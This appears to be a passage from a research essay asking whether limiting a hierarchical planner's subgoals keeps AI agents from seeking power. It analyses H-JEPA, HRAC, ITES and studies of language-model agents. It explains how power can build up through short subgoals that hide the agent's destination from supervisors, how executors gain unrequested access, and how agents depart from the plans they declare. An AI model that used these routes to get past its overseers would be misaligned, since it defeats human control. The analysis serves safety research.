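People chose the x–y goals by hand. H-JEPA (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) instead learns from data what information its goals should keep. It is a stack of up to four levels, each a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts the next latent state instead of the next image.

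The bottom level predicts five simulation steps ahead. The second level takes every other latent state from the bottom level, maps it into its own latent space, and predicts ten steps ahead. The third predicts twenty. Every level learns by reducing the squared error of its predictions. A network that always output the same numbers would make no errors, so a second training term forces the latent states to spread out.

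Planning then runs from the top down:

1. The system encodes two images at every level, one of the current scene and one of the desired outcome.
2. The top level searches for a few coarse actions that would bring its predicted latent state as close as possible to the desired one.
3. The first latent state on this predicted path becomes the subgoal for the level below.
4. That level searches for finer actions that would reach the subgoal, and hands a subgoal of its own to the next level down.
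5. The bottom level outputs motor commands. The robot carries out ten steps of them, and the system plans again.

In the fourth step, the lower level scores a plan by the cost

‖E(ẑ) − g‖²

where ẑ is the latent state the lower level predicts, E is the upper level's encoder, which converts ẑ into the upper level's space, g is the subgoal, and ‖·‖² is squared distance. E therefore does the job of the goal map φ. Anything that E discards has no effect on the cost, and the lower level can aim for any state that E places near g.

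Zhang and colleagues also restrict the upper levels' search to the range of coarse actions seen in training. This limits the subgoals the planner can produce, but it tends to exclude unfamiliar moves rather than dangerous ones.

In the Visual AntMaze test, a four-legged robot with eight joints has to walk to a target in a simulated maze, using camera images and readings from its own joints. It succeeded 18% of the time with one level, 39% with two, 73% with three and 63% with four. An attempt counted as a success if the robot came close enough to the target's x–y position in time. The score did not depend on how the robot stood when it got there or what it bumped into.

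Compression itself accounts for part of the gain. A system with the same three timescales but one shared latent space succeeded a little more than half as often as H-JEPA. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the distances that guide the search. In the bottom level's space, almost all places far from the target appear equally distant, so distance gives the search little guidance. In the higher spaces, distance falls smoothly along the corridors. Designers therefore have reasons unrelated to safety for compressing goals, and a space compressed for performance may keep information that a safety team would leave out.

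### What the higher levels drop

Zhang and colleagues tested what each level had kept by freezing the trained models and fitting small networks, called probes, to recover facts about the scene from the latent states alone. In Visual AntMaze, the probes recovered the robot's position accurately at every level, but its leg pose and other details of its body were harder to recover at higher levels. A second environment had four rooms, a dot the agent controlled and a distractor dot that moved by itself and jumped to a random place about every 35 steps. Higher levels kept track of the agent's dot but kept less and less information about the distractor.

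The same method dropped very little detail in manipulation tasks. The second level kept nearly as much as the first when a robot had to push a T-shaped block or lift a cube, and also on DROID, a large collection of videos of real robot arms. The loss of detail correlates with how unevenly the parts of a scene change. In the environments where detail disappeared, the fastest-changing part varied 3 to 13 times as fast as the slowest, compared with less than 2 times in the manipulation tasks. Designers who rely on this kind of compression might therefore get a substantial restriction in a maze and almost none in a manipulation task, without having chosen either result.

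This happens because training adjusts both the encoder and the predictor to reduce prediction error, and one way to reduce it is to stop encoding whatever the predictor gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues prove that if an encoder keeps a feature that changes truly at random, some prediction error remains however good the predictor is. An encoder that keeps only the fixed background can avoid error.

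The training drops details because they are hard to predict, whether or not they are harmless. In the four rooms, the distractor was harmless because it never collided with the agent or affected its task. But the paper's examples of distractors in real scenes are other agents and shadows. In a kitchen, this training would tend to drop a wandering toddler but keep a wall clock or a fan, because these move predictably and keeping them does not make prediction harder.

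In the DROID dataset, the rooms, lighting and objects change from one recording to the next. An encoder trained on it purely for prediction kept the identity of the room and discarded even the moving robot arm, so planning with it was no better than leaving the arm still. The researchers fixed this by also training the system to infer the robot's action from the latent states before and after it. This rewards the encoder for keeping information about the arm, but not about a person whose movements don't depend on the robot's.

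Compressing the goal space also weakens one argument for restricting the planner's goals, which is that the planner would keep its full foresight. That argument assumes the goal space and the world model are separate. In H-JEPA, each upper level makes its predictions in the same latent space that supplies its subgoals. If that space omits the toddler, the planner can't specify where the toddler should be or predict where the toddler will be.

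This kind of compression may weaken restrictions on power-seeking less than it weakens other safety restrictions. Many facts that give an agent power change slowly, such as who holds a key, how much money is in an account and whether an off switch works. A method that keeps facts that change slowly and predictably would probably keep these but drop brief hazards. Nobody has tested this with H-JEPA, whose mazes contain no keys or money.

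### When the latent state omits a hazard

A safety mechanism can fail when it lacks relevant information. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this on a real robot arm in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* The arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a safety filter trained inside a latent world model was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. A filter that learned from ordinary camera images, which show little about temperature, failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials. Another filter that also had an infrared camera lifted the pan in time in every trial.

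In a second test, the arm tipped an opaque bottle of rice. The model with only a camera could recognise a spill once it happened, but it had rated a spill as unlikely for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model with a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake only once. Kim and colleagues therefore distinguish between a hazard that the model can't detect and one that it detects too late.

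In the wax experiment, the sensor caused the problem rather than the compression, because the images barely captured the fact. Compression can also remove a fact that the sensors do record. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) considers compression a safety failure when it removes information needed to foresee a hazard, even if enough remains to earn reward or reconstruct the image. High reward and sharp reconstructions are therefore weak evidence that a latent space is safe.

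A quick check for the missing fact can also mislead. Kim and colleagues tested how well a simple probe could tell safe wax from overheated wax using the encoded camera images. The probe was right 87% of the time, but most of the examples were safe. When they gave safe and unsafe examples equal weight, its accuracy fell to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Training with extra sensors can help even if the robot later has only a camera, because the model learns to represent temperature and infer it from any visible signs. Kim and colleagues found that this made the arm safer, though also more cautious. But the designers had to know that temperature mattered. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues more generally that choosing what a compressed state must retain also determines what it should discard. A designer who wants to exclude only dangerous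 goals still has to specify which facts the state can't safely omit.

### A goal as the name of a behaviour

Nachum and colleagues offer a different way to think about goals that explains why a planner can cause things it can't describe. When the planner outputs goal g in state s, the controller behaves in some particular way, written Ψ(s, g), for the next k steps. For the planner, a goal is then "an identifier to a low-level behavior", much as a button number identifies what a machine does when someone presses that button. If the controller opens the back door when given the corner of the kitchen as a goal, the planner can cause the door to open by outputting that goal.

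This view gives an exact meaning to the cost of a restricted goal space. Let V*(s) be the value, in state s, of the best planner that can choose any k-step behaviour directly. Let V_Ψ(s) be the value of the best planner that can act only by choosing goals. The suboptimality is the largest gap between them in any state:

SubOpt(Ψ) = max over s of [V*(s) − V_Ψ(s)]

The simplest case is k = 1, where each behaviour is a single action. Write P(s, a) for the probabilities of the possible next states when the agent takes action a in state s. The coverage condition requires that, for every state s and every action a, there is some goal g for which

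D(P(s, a), P(s, Ψ(s, g))) ≤ ε

Here D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. The number ε is the largest mismatch the condition allows. In words, whatever the controller could do, some goal makes it do something with nearly the same effect. If the condition holds, then

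SubOpt(Ψ) ≤ Cε, with C = 2γR/(1 − γ)²

R is the size of the largest reward, positive or negative, that any state can give. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward n steps away by γⁿ, so later rewards count for less.

The constant C can be large. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, it is 19,800. Total discounted reward then lies between −100 and 100, so no planner could lose more than 200 anyway. The bound is therefore informative only if ε is below about 0.01.

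When the planner chooses a goal every k steps, the condition covers every k-step behaviour instead of every action, and ε limits a weighted average of the mismatch over the k steps. The constant becomes

C = 2γR/((1 − γ)(1 − γᵏ))

which is about 2,070 for k = 10. In that average, the state after the tenth step carries 91% of the weight, and the nine steps on the way share the other 9%. A goal space can therefore meet the condition with a small ε even though its goals match the wanted behaviour less closely on the way than at the end.

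The condition applies to full states, including the facts that φ discards. Two routes to the sink count as different behaviours if only one of them breaks the vase. Meeting the condition therefore requires goals that can elicit nearly every effect the controller can produce, including any that bring power. The bound guarantees a small loss when ε is small, but a large ε doesn't imply a large loss, because the goal space may omit many behaviours that the task doesn't need.

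### Why a few numbers can stand for many behaviours

Limiting a goal space to very few dimensions doesn't necessarily exclude most behaviours. Nachum and colleagues trained goal spaces with only two dimensions. For a robot walking along a U-shaped corridor, the two learned numbers approximated a map of its x–y path, even when it had to learn from a coarse overhead image, and they were enough to steer it through the whole corridor.

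Even a one-dimensional goal space can encode any number of behaviours in principle, because a real-valued coordinate can take unlimited values. For example, the first two decimal places could identify a destination, the next two a route and the next two an object to pick up on the way. Computers store numbers with limited precision, but a 32-bit number can still take about 4 billion values, and a pair of them about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The practical limit is how many of these values the controller learns to treat differently, which designers can't determine from the number of dimensions.

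A discrete code puts a firm ceiling on the count. Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, describe Director, a two-level agent that learns to act from camera images or game screens. Its world model summarises the situation in 1,024 numbers, too many for the planner to choose one by one. A second network compresses them into a code of eight variables, each with eight possible values. The planner picks a code every eight steps, and a decoder expands it into a full target of 1,024 numbers for the controller. The number of possible codes is

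8⁸ = 16,777,216

or about 16.8 million. That is far more than any approved list that people could review carefully. Ten choices in a row allow about 10⁷² sequences, compared with 10¹³ for the list of 20 subgoals considered earlier.

Director also differs from the kitchen robot in that its goals specify the whole state. The code limits the number of possible targets, but the decoder fills in every part of each one. The researchers suggest masks as future work, which would let the planner set targets only for the parts of the state that matter at the moment. This would make the planner more flexible, but its goals could then leave out things like the vase, as the kitchen robot's goal did.

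Director's learned compression of the goal space didn't keep resources out of the planner's goals, but nobody had designed it to do so. In Crafter, a survival game that rewards players for gathering materials and making tools, the planner's goals included having more wood and stone and having wooden tools. When night fell, its goals included reaching a cave or a small island where the player could hide from monsters. Because of Crafter's rewards, the resource goals don't show that the planner discovered resources were useful for some other purpose.

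### How codes acquire meanings nobody assigned

If the goal map, the planner and the controller all learn together, the meaning of a code can change during training. The planner is trained to choose codes that reliably lead to reward, whether or not they still match a designer's description. Suppose the designers inspect the household robot early in training and label one code "go to the counter". Later the controller learns a faster route that pushes a drawer open on the way. Open drawers help the robot earn reward, so the planner begins to output the code whenever an open drawer would be useful. The label is still true, since the robot does go to the counter, but the planner now uses the code to open the drawer.

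Nachum and colleagues observed parts of this process in a task where a robot had to push a small block through a U-shaped maze. They altered the robot's coordinates in the recorded observations, then the block's, and measured how far the learned codes moved. Changing the block's coordinates moved the codes much more, except near the start of the maze, where changing either one moved them. This suits the task, because the reward depended mainly on the block's position, but nobody had told the system that its goals should describe the block.

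A state's code can also change during training. In *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tracked one batch of states as a robot learned to explore a maze. Between training steps 150,000 and 200,000, the goal map moved some of those states to new places in the goal space, which would have made a designer's notes on what each region meant out of date. To make learning more stable, the researchers penalized changes to codes that already worked well, and this penalty would also help keep the notes accurate.

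Two goals that people regard as opposites can even end up with the same code. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, give the example of an agent on a number line that can step left or right. If a code records only the distance to the goal, then "one step left" and "one step right" have the same code. The distance is all the agent needs to estimate how long the goal will take to reach, but the controller can't tell which way to go. Hyeon and colleagues call a code action-sufficient if

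I(A; G | S, Z) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The equation means that once the state S and the code Z are known, the full goal G reveals nothing more about the best action A. They prove that a code can contain everything needed to estimate value and still fail this test.

They also found this failure on a simulated task of moving cubes with a robot arm. They gave the controller perfect subgoals, so any failure had to come from the code or the controller. A controller whose codes came from value estimates succeeded far less often than one whose codes were trained together with its actions, even though the value estimates were reliable. Giving goals different codes when they require different actions improves performance, but a harmless outcome and a harmful one can still share a code if both require the same actions.

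### When people can inspect a latent goal

A latent goal space is easier to inspect if it is small, its meaning stays fixed, and people can turn its codes into pictures. Director's code is small enough for people to view every entry. One person viewing a picture per second without a break would need 194 days, and a team with software to group similar pictures could be much faster. Hafner and colleagues suggest that decoded goals could help people find the cause of a failure afterwards, and sometimes intervene while the agent is running. They also state that Director doesn't try to solve safety problems directly.

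Training the planner separately from the encoder keeps the meanings of latent states fixed. *FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen et al., 2026) freezes a trained encoder, so a given image always has the same latent state. It then trains a planner to predict the next subgoal in successful demonstrations of pushing a T-shaped block into position. The planner imitates the demonstrations' subgoals instead of searching the whole space for the highest-scoring one, so it has much less opportunity to find a useful but unintended code. With random starting positions, the planner succeeded 82% of the time after training on 8,318 demonstrations and 76% after training on only 200 carefully selected ones. A person could watch all 200 and remove any that contained an unwanted step.

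Decoding subgoals into pictures also helped Masip and colleagues tell failures apart. In some, the picture showed a sensible subgoal but the robot drifted away from it. In others, the planner had produced a poor subgoal, such as one with no robot in it. They worked with one simple simulated task, where a bad subgoal is obvious at a glance.

A low predicted distance to the subgoal is a poor substitute for checking where the plan actually leads. *WARP-JEPA* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of planning with frozen H-JEPA models on the same block-pushing task. The standard search found plans with a predicted final cost of 16.9 and succeeded 42% of the time. A planner that stayed closer to demonstrated actions had a predicted cost of 73.7 but succeeded 48% of the time. The paper suggests that the search exploits errors in the world model, so its plans look better in the latent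 space than they are in practice.

Pictures of subgoals also leave out information. Director's targets can include speeds, which a still image doesn't show, so a goal of standing by the door and a goal of running past it could look alike. H-JEPA's pictures come from a decoder trained afterwards, which can show only what the latent state contains. In the four-room environment, the distractor dot fades from the pictures at higher levels although it is still in the room. A supervisor who checked a household robot's subgoal this way might see an empty doorway whether the subgoal required the doorway to be empty or allowed a child to be standing in it.

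## Do subgoals that must be reachable soon keep the agent away from power?

A reachability constraint limits how long a subgoal can take to reach (half a minute, for the household robot), but not what the subgoal can describe. Designers would only have to estimate how long each subgoal takes to reach, without working out which facts are dangerous or foreseeing every harmful subgoal.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues built a version of this constraint, called HRAC, to speed up learning, not for safety (*Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). A planner that can choose any point in a large goal space spends much of its training on subgoals the controller can't reach in the time it has, and the controller learns little from failing to reach them.

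### How HRAC measures "soon"

Straight-line distance says little about how soon a robot can get somewhere, because it may be 30 centimetres from the supply cupboard with a wall in between. HRAC instead uses the shortest transition distance, which counts steps:

d(s, s′) = min over policies π of E[T(s, s′) | π]

Here T(s, s′) is the number of steps the agent takes to first reach state s′ from s, and E is the average over chance events. The distance from s to s′ can differ from the distance back. For example, a robot might need one step to knock a vase off a shelf, but no number of steps will restore the vase.

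The adjacent region of a state contains every subgoal within k steps of it:

G(s, k) = {g in G : d(s, φ⁻¹(g)) ≤ k}

φ⁻¹(g) stands for the state that the goal g refers to. This definition treats each goal as a single state, although a compressed goal such as "the spot beside the sink" covers many states. The region also moves with the agent, so a subgoal that is too far away now may become available a minute later.

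Calculating these distances exactly is often as hard as learning to reach every goal. HRAC therefore learns only whether the agent can get from one state to another within k steps. It keeps a table of the states the agent has visited, and marks two states as adjacent if the agent has ever travelled from one to the other in k steps or fewer. A neural network, the adjacency network, then learns to assign each goal a point in a new space. Training pushes the points for adjacent goals to within a distance ε of each other, and the points for all other pairs further apart. The network can then estimate whether pairs that aren't in the table are adjacent.

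Because the table comes from the agent's own journeys, the set of permitted subgoals grows as the agent finds quicker routes, even if k stays fixed. A fast software agent might be able to open an account, rent a server and copy itself there within half a minute.

### From a rule to a penalty

Zhang, Guo and colleagues found the strict rule hard to optimise, so they replaced it with a penalty. During training, the planner loses

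η · max(d/k − 1, 0)

for each subgoal, where η is a weight that the designers choose. With k = 10, a subgoal up to ten steps away costs nothing, one 15 steps away costs 0.5η, and one 30 steps away costs 2η.

This makes HRAC's constraint a guardrail, like the costs in LeCun's proposal, rather than a smaller goal space. The planner can still learn to output a distant subgoal if the extra reward outweighs the penalty. HRAC has no component that rejects such a subgoal while the robot is running, so designers who wanted a real restriction would have to add one.

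The penalty sped up learning. The researchers tested HRAC on two grid worlds and three tasks for a simulated four-legged robot, with subgoals that described only the agent's x–y position. HRAC learned faster and ended with more reward than the other hierarchical methods in four of the five tasks, and roughly tied with the best of them in the fifth. Using a perfect table of distances instead of the learned network made little difference, so the network was accurate enough for these tasks.

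### Why the best plan survives

Zhang, Guo and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, the planner loses nothing by following the strict rule. Their Theorem 1 covers a single subgoal. Suppose the planner sets a distant goal g, and the controller always takes a shortest route. The controller has only k steps before the planner sets another subgoal, so it gets only as far as some intermediate state, which the planner could have set as the subgoal instead. The part of the route up to that state is also a shortest route to it, since a quicker way there would give a quicker way to g. The controller therefore takes the same k actions for either subgoal.

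Theorem 2 extends this to a whole plan. For every subgoal g in the planner's best sequence, there is a subgoal g̃ within k steps such that

V(s, g̃) = V(s, g)

where V(s, g) is again the total reward the planner expects after asking for g. The suboptimality of the constraint is therefore zero.

Both theorems assume a deterministic world, an optimal controller, and strongly connected states, which means the agent can get from any state to any other. The last assumption fails in real environments whenever something irreversible happens, such as a vase breaking. But the proof uses it only to guarantee that a route to the distant goal exists, so the same reasoning covers a plan with irreversible steps, provided the agent can carry it out.

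In a random world, the constraint can cost the planner something. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adjacency Constraint for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the loss is at most

μkR / (2(1 − γ)²)

where R is the largest reward for one step and γ is the discount factor, which the planner here applies once per subgoal. The number μ, the transition mismatch rate, measures how unreliably the controller reaches nearby subgoals. To define it, suppose the planner sets g and chance determines where the agent is k steps later. Alternatively, the planner could draw one of those possible end states at random, with the same probabilities, and set it as the subgoal. The mismatch rate is the largest difference this can make to the probability of ending up in any particular state. In a deterministic world it is zero, which gives the earlier result.

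The bound is loose. With μ = 0.01, k = 10, R = 1 and γ = 0.99, it allows a loss of 500 when the highest possible total is 1,000. So it doesn't guarantee that a planner will do well in a noisy world, but it also gives no reason to think the constraint will block dangerous plans. When the researchers added random noise to the robot's position in two of the tasks, HRAC eventually performed about as well as it did with very little noise.

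The theorem for random worlds also uses a more permissive rule, which allows any subgoal that the agent has a nonzero chance of reaching within k steps. For example, this rule permits "own the building" if there is a one-in-a-billion chance that somebody will sign the building over to the robot in the next half-minute.

The constraint preserves the best policy, which is good news for an engineer but bad news for a safety team, because it does so even if that policy gains power. Suppose a household robot needs ten minutes to get the key to the supply cupboard. A planner that can't set the key as a subgoal can still get it through 20 subgoals of half a minute each. The best policy may well include steps like these, since Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options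 open.

HRAC's tests include Key-Chest, a task in which an agent on a 13-by-17 grid has to pick up a key and use it to open a chest. The planner can only set positions as subgoals, but it learned to send the agent to the key's cell and then to the chest. The agent received one point for the key and five for the chest, so the task doesn't show that a planner will look for useful resources without a direct reward for getting them.

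### A corridor of 1,000 cells

Suppose an agent stands just outside a corridor of 1,000 cells and moves one cell per step. If each subgoal must be reachable within k = 10 steps, the planner can't start by setting cell 1,000 as a subgoal. But it can set cell 10, then cell 20, and so on, reaching the far end after a hundred subgoals. The closure of the goal space is therefore the whole corridor, as it would be without the constraint.

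Now suppose that the planner can set only 30 subgoals before it has to stop. The agent can't get past cell 300, whatever its objective, so if there is a key in cell 600, the key is out of reach. The furthest cell is the number of subgoals multiplied by k:

| Steps per subgoal (k) | Number of subgoals | Furthest cell |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 30 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 | 300 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 |

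Requiring each subgoal to be reachable sooner has no effect if the planner can set more subgoals. The total budget of steps does limit the agent because, unlike the reachability constraint, it can rule out the best policy. However, the budget can also rule out harmless plans, such as going to a charging dock in cell 400.

A budget is harder to enforce outside a corridor. If the agent gets 30 new subgoals every morning and starts where it stopped the night before, it will have the key by the end of the second day. It might find a lift from cell 250 to cell 900, just as a quickly written email can have far-reaching effects. It could also use its last subgoal to ask a person or another robot to fetch the key. The budget doesn't stop the planner from valuing what happens after the agent stops, so a capable planner would have a reason to look for shortcuts like these.

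Errors won't necessarily limit the agent, because error correction can let it complete a long chain of short steps even though each step is a chance to fail. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading language models had been failing with more than about six disks.

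The researchers used separate calls to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. Each call received only the general strategy, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move. The system asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. If one answer in a thousand is wrong, a run without voting would almost certainly fail within the first ten thousand moves. By the paper's formula, voting reduces the chance of a wrong move to about one in a billion, so the whole run would succeed about 99.9% of the time. The actual run finished without errors.

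The researchers supplied the strategy, so the experiment tests whether a system can carry out a long plan, not whether it can find one. It shows that a system can complete a very long task through very short subtasks, since no individual call had to plan more than one move ahead.

Engineers now use nearby subgoals to help robots with long tasks. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, describes a planner whose model generates states the agent could reach within a fixed number of steps. The planner links several of these states into a path towards the goal, and a lower-level world model finds the actions to get from each state to the next. The system replans from wherever the agent ends up until it reaches the goal. The researchers tested it on mazes and block-pushing tasks that lasted hundreds to thousands of steps, and it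 performed 135% better than planning with a single-level world model.

This system limits the distance to each subgoal to keep plans feasible. Keeping each jump short and close to what the model saw in training removes many "wormholes", jumps that the model predicts but that are impossible in the real world. *Strict Subgoal Execution* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also separates reachable subgoals from unreachable ones to make long tasks more reliable. A planner that stops pursuing impossible plans is better at carrying out possible ones, including any that gain power.

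### Adding a safety score

Near subgoals may still be useful for safety if something else checks them. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, added such a check to HRAC and called the resulting system ITES. The designers limit the total number of steps the agent can spend in marked danger zones per attempt. A neural network called the cost model learns from the agent's experience to estimate how likely a state is to be safe.

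Training adjusts the planner to make the following sum as small as possible:

− expected task reward
+ β₁ × (how far the subgoal lies beyond k steps)
− β₂ × (probability that the subgoal is safe)
+ λ × (expected cost over the rest of the attempt)

The designers fix the weights β₁ and β₂, while λ rises automatically when the expected cost is over the limit and falls towards zero when it is under. The researchers included expected cost because, with the safety probability alone, the planner could choose a safe spot behind an obstacle and leave the controller to find a long way around.

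The controller has its own safety term. During training, a world model predicts the state that the controller's actions will lead to after a random number of steps, up to k − 1, and the cost model scores that state.

The researchers tested ITES on three tasks they class as long-horizon. In two, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze without going too close to the walls. In the third, a robot arm had to push an object to a target without taking it through a danger zone. The table shows averages over five training runs with different random seeds.

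| Task | Steps per attempt | Success rate | Cost | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 500 | 88% | 15.2 ± 17.3 | 25 |
| W-shaped maze | 500 | 35% | 183 ± 16.5 | 200 |
| Pushing an object | 100 | 42% | 12.8 ± 0.9 | 25 |

ITES kept the average cost under the limit in all three tasks. But if 17.3 is the standard deviation across the five runs in the C-shaped maze, at least one run must have exceeded the limit of 25, because five costs between 0 and 25 with an average of 15.2 can't vary that much. The limits also allow some time in danger. In the W-shaped maze, the robot could spend 40% of its time in the danger zone and still count as safe.

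Single-level methods did much worse at the tasks. In the C-shaped maze, three of the six never reached the goal, and the best of the others succeeded 38% of the time but incurred more than three times the permitted cost. The three that never reached it had low costs mainly because the robot stayed where it was.

In the C-shaped maze, requiring subgoals to be reachable soon didn't keep the robot away from a wall until the designers also specified that walls were dangerous. HRAC without any safety term took a path through the danger zone. HRAC, ITES and a version of HRAC with a standard cost penalty all succeeded about nine times in ten, and the researchers report that ITES reduced cost violations by 42%.

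The researchers removed parts of ITES one at a time to find out which mattered. In the C-shaped maze, the planner's safety terms reduced cost substantially, and adding the controller's safety term reduced it further. The controller's term also made cost more consistent between runs, because without it the robot could enter the danger zone on its way to a safe subgoal.

Near subgoals did contribute to safety in another way, because the cost model works from local information and can judge a subgoal accurately only if it is close. In a simpler navigation task, the researchers removed the planner and left a single-level agent to check its own actions in imagination. It could look only ten steps ahead before the world model's predictions became unreliable, and its costs were much higher than those of ITES. The best argument for a reachability constraint as a safety measure is that it keeps the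 planner's choices within the range where a checker can predict what will happen.

Such a checker requires the robot to keep using a planner after training. The earlier paper *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* (Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues, 2024) used subgoals only to guide a robot's training. The finished robot acts without a planner, so designers would have no subgoals to restrict.

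### Why power is harder to mark than a wall

The danger zones in these tasks depend only on where the robot or the object is now. A simulator can label every position as safe or unsafe, and the robot can enter the unsafe ones as often as needed without hurting anyone. The cost model in ITES needed this experience. After 30,000 random steps in the C-shaped maze, it recognised only 20–30% of the hazardous states, and it needed about 500,000 training steps to become competent. No one can let an agent gain control over its operators thousands of times to collect examples of what to avoid, and simulating that would be much harder than simulating a maze.

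Power can also build up over many steps. ITES could in principle account for this, because one of its terms adds up the expected cost over the rest of the attempt. If designers could write a cost that rose with the agent's power, the planner would learn to avoid plans that accumulate power. But Byrnes's objection to LeCun's guardrails, that nobody knows how to write the cost, applies here too. Without such a cost, the system would have to recognise power-seeking in each subgoal separately.

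A result from Turner and colleagues suggests how little a single subgoal may reveal. They measure the power of a state by averaging, over many possible reward functions, how much reward an optimal agent could get from there. They rescale the average so that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, power does too. If an agent can step from s to s′ and back again with certainty, then

|Power(s) − Power(s′)| ≤ (c − b)(1 − γ)

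where b and c are the lowest and highest possible rewards. With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, one such step changes power by at most 0.01, and a subgoal ten steps away changes it by at most 0.1. An alarm that went off only when a single subgoal raised power by more than 0.1 would never sound, yet the bound would allow ten subgoals in a row to cover the whole scale.

The bound applies only to steps the agent can reverse immediately. Other steps, such as destroying an off switch, could change the agent's power a great deal at once, and a check on single subgoals might catch that. The bound shows only that power could build up without any large jump, not that it will.

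*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) gives an example in which a robot's power builds up even though its objective is to increase a person's power. The robot can open a series of boxes, each containing switches that control different parts of the world. The person can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches in each box. The robot hands over the switches the person can read and goes straight on to the next box, because handing over switches that the person can't use would waste time.

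Suppose each box holds five switches, and the person can read the labels on only two. The robot hands over those two and keeps the other three, so after ten boxes the person has 20 switches and the robot has 30. Opening the next box and handing over the switches the person can read are both subgoals that take only a few steps, and both help the person. At first the robot has no use for the switches it keeps. But if the next box opens only after someone flips the switches left over from the last one, the robot will flip them, whatever else they control.

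Some gains in power come only from combining steps that are harmless separately, just as a harmless soda can becomes dangerous in a microwave. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves more generally that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden goal by pooling their capabilities, even if neither can reach it alone.

Breaking a plan into nearby subgoals gives people more chances to interrupt it. In the corridor, the planner has to set 60 subgoals before the agent reaches the key in cell 600, and a supervisor could stop it at any of them. But each subgoal reveals less about where the agent is going. A planner without the constraint might output "cell 600", and a supervisor who knew about the key could object immediately. With the constraint, the supervisor sees "cell 10", which is also the first subgoal on the way to every cell beyond it.

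## Does restricting the planner also restrict the level that carries out its subgoals?

Limiting the planner's subgoals restricts the whole agent only if the level below it makes no long-term plans of its own. That is a reasonable assumption for many robots, but a poor one for agents whose lower level is a language model.

### A walking policy and an office assistant

The four-legged robots in the maze experiments have a simple controller, a trained policy that takes the state of the robot's body and a target and outputs a force for each joint. It has no representation of money or passwords. Such a controller can still do damage. In the ITES experiments it could enter a danger zone on its way to a safe subgoal, and a latent goal doesn't constrain any part of the state that the goal map discards. But the controller has no incentive to seek power, because its reward depends only on the current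 subgoal.

Suppose the lower level is a language model with a web browser, a file system and a company email account. The planner picks "prepare the monthly sales report" from its approved list. The lower level then has to make its own plan: find the figures, get access to the database, write a script and check the totals. "Get access to the database" is a convergent subgoal, since access helps with many other jobs. It never appears in the planner's output, so the approved list doesn't restrict it.

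The planner picks subgoals from the restricted goal space G′, but the executor picks intermediate aims from its own space H, which stays the same when the designers shrink G′. If the executor can write any sentence as its next aim, H contains every subgoal that the designers removed from G′. To work out the closure of the approved list, the designers would therefore have to know what the executor might do while it works on each entry.

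The executor's incentive to gain power grows with the size of the job, just as the planner's grows with its horizon. Administrator rights may not be worth the effort for a job with five files, but they could save a lot of work on a job with 200. Very small subgoals remove this incentive. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, for example, each call to the model chose a single move, so preparation could not help. But engineers often use a language model as the executor because it can take on a large job and solve problems along the way.

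### How often agents keep to their own plans

People also learn little from reviewing a plan if the executor then does something else. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) measured how often three language models (DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) departed from their plans on four benchmarks. ALFWorld has chores in a simulated home, Mind2Web and WebArena have tasks on websites, and SWE-bench Verified has bugs to fix in real software.

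In the basic set-up, the model wrote a plan, received it back as text, and then worked in a ReAct loop, repeatedly taking an action, reading the result and deciding what to do next. The software did not force it to follow the plan.

A rule-based checker then compared the plan with the record of actions. It ignored any step that didn't call for an action and counted the plan as kept only if every remaining step matched something the agent had done, in the declared order. The agent could take extra actions between steps without penalty. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the three models.

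| Benchmark | All plans kept | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 6–7 steps | Plans of 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 21.5–27.4% | 36.5–49.6% | 4.8–21.4% | 0–1.2% |
| Mind2Web | 28.2–44.6% | 24.8–39.2% | 13.4–31.2% | 8.6–12.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.1–25.4% | 13.3–25.6% | 4.1–15.5% | 5.6–21.2% |
| WebArena | 42.2–67.9% | 59.1–68.7% | 39.7–64.1% | 18.4–52.3% |

Longer plans fail more often partly because, under the rule, a single unmatched step fails the whole plan. If each step had an independent 80% chance of a match, 33% of five-step plans would pass but only 11% of ten-step plans. The fall on ALFWorld was steeper. Qwen3.6 kept 36.5% of its plans of four or five steps and 1.2% of those with eight to ten. The limit of 24 actions per run may have contributed, since it left less room to finish a long plan.

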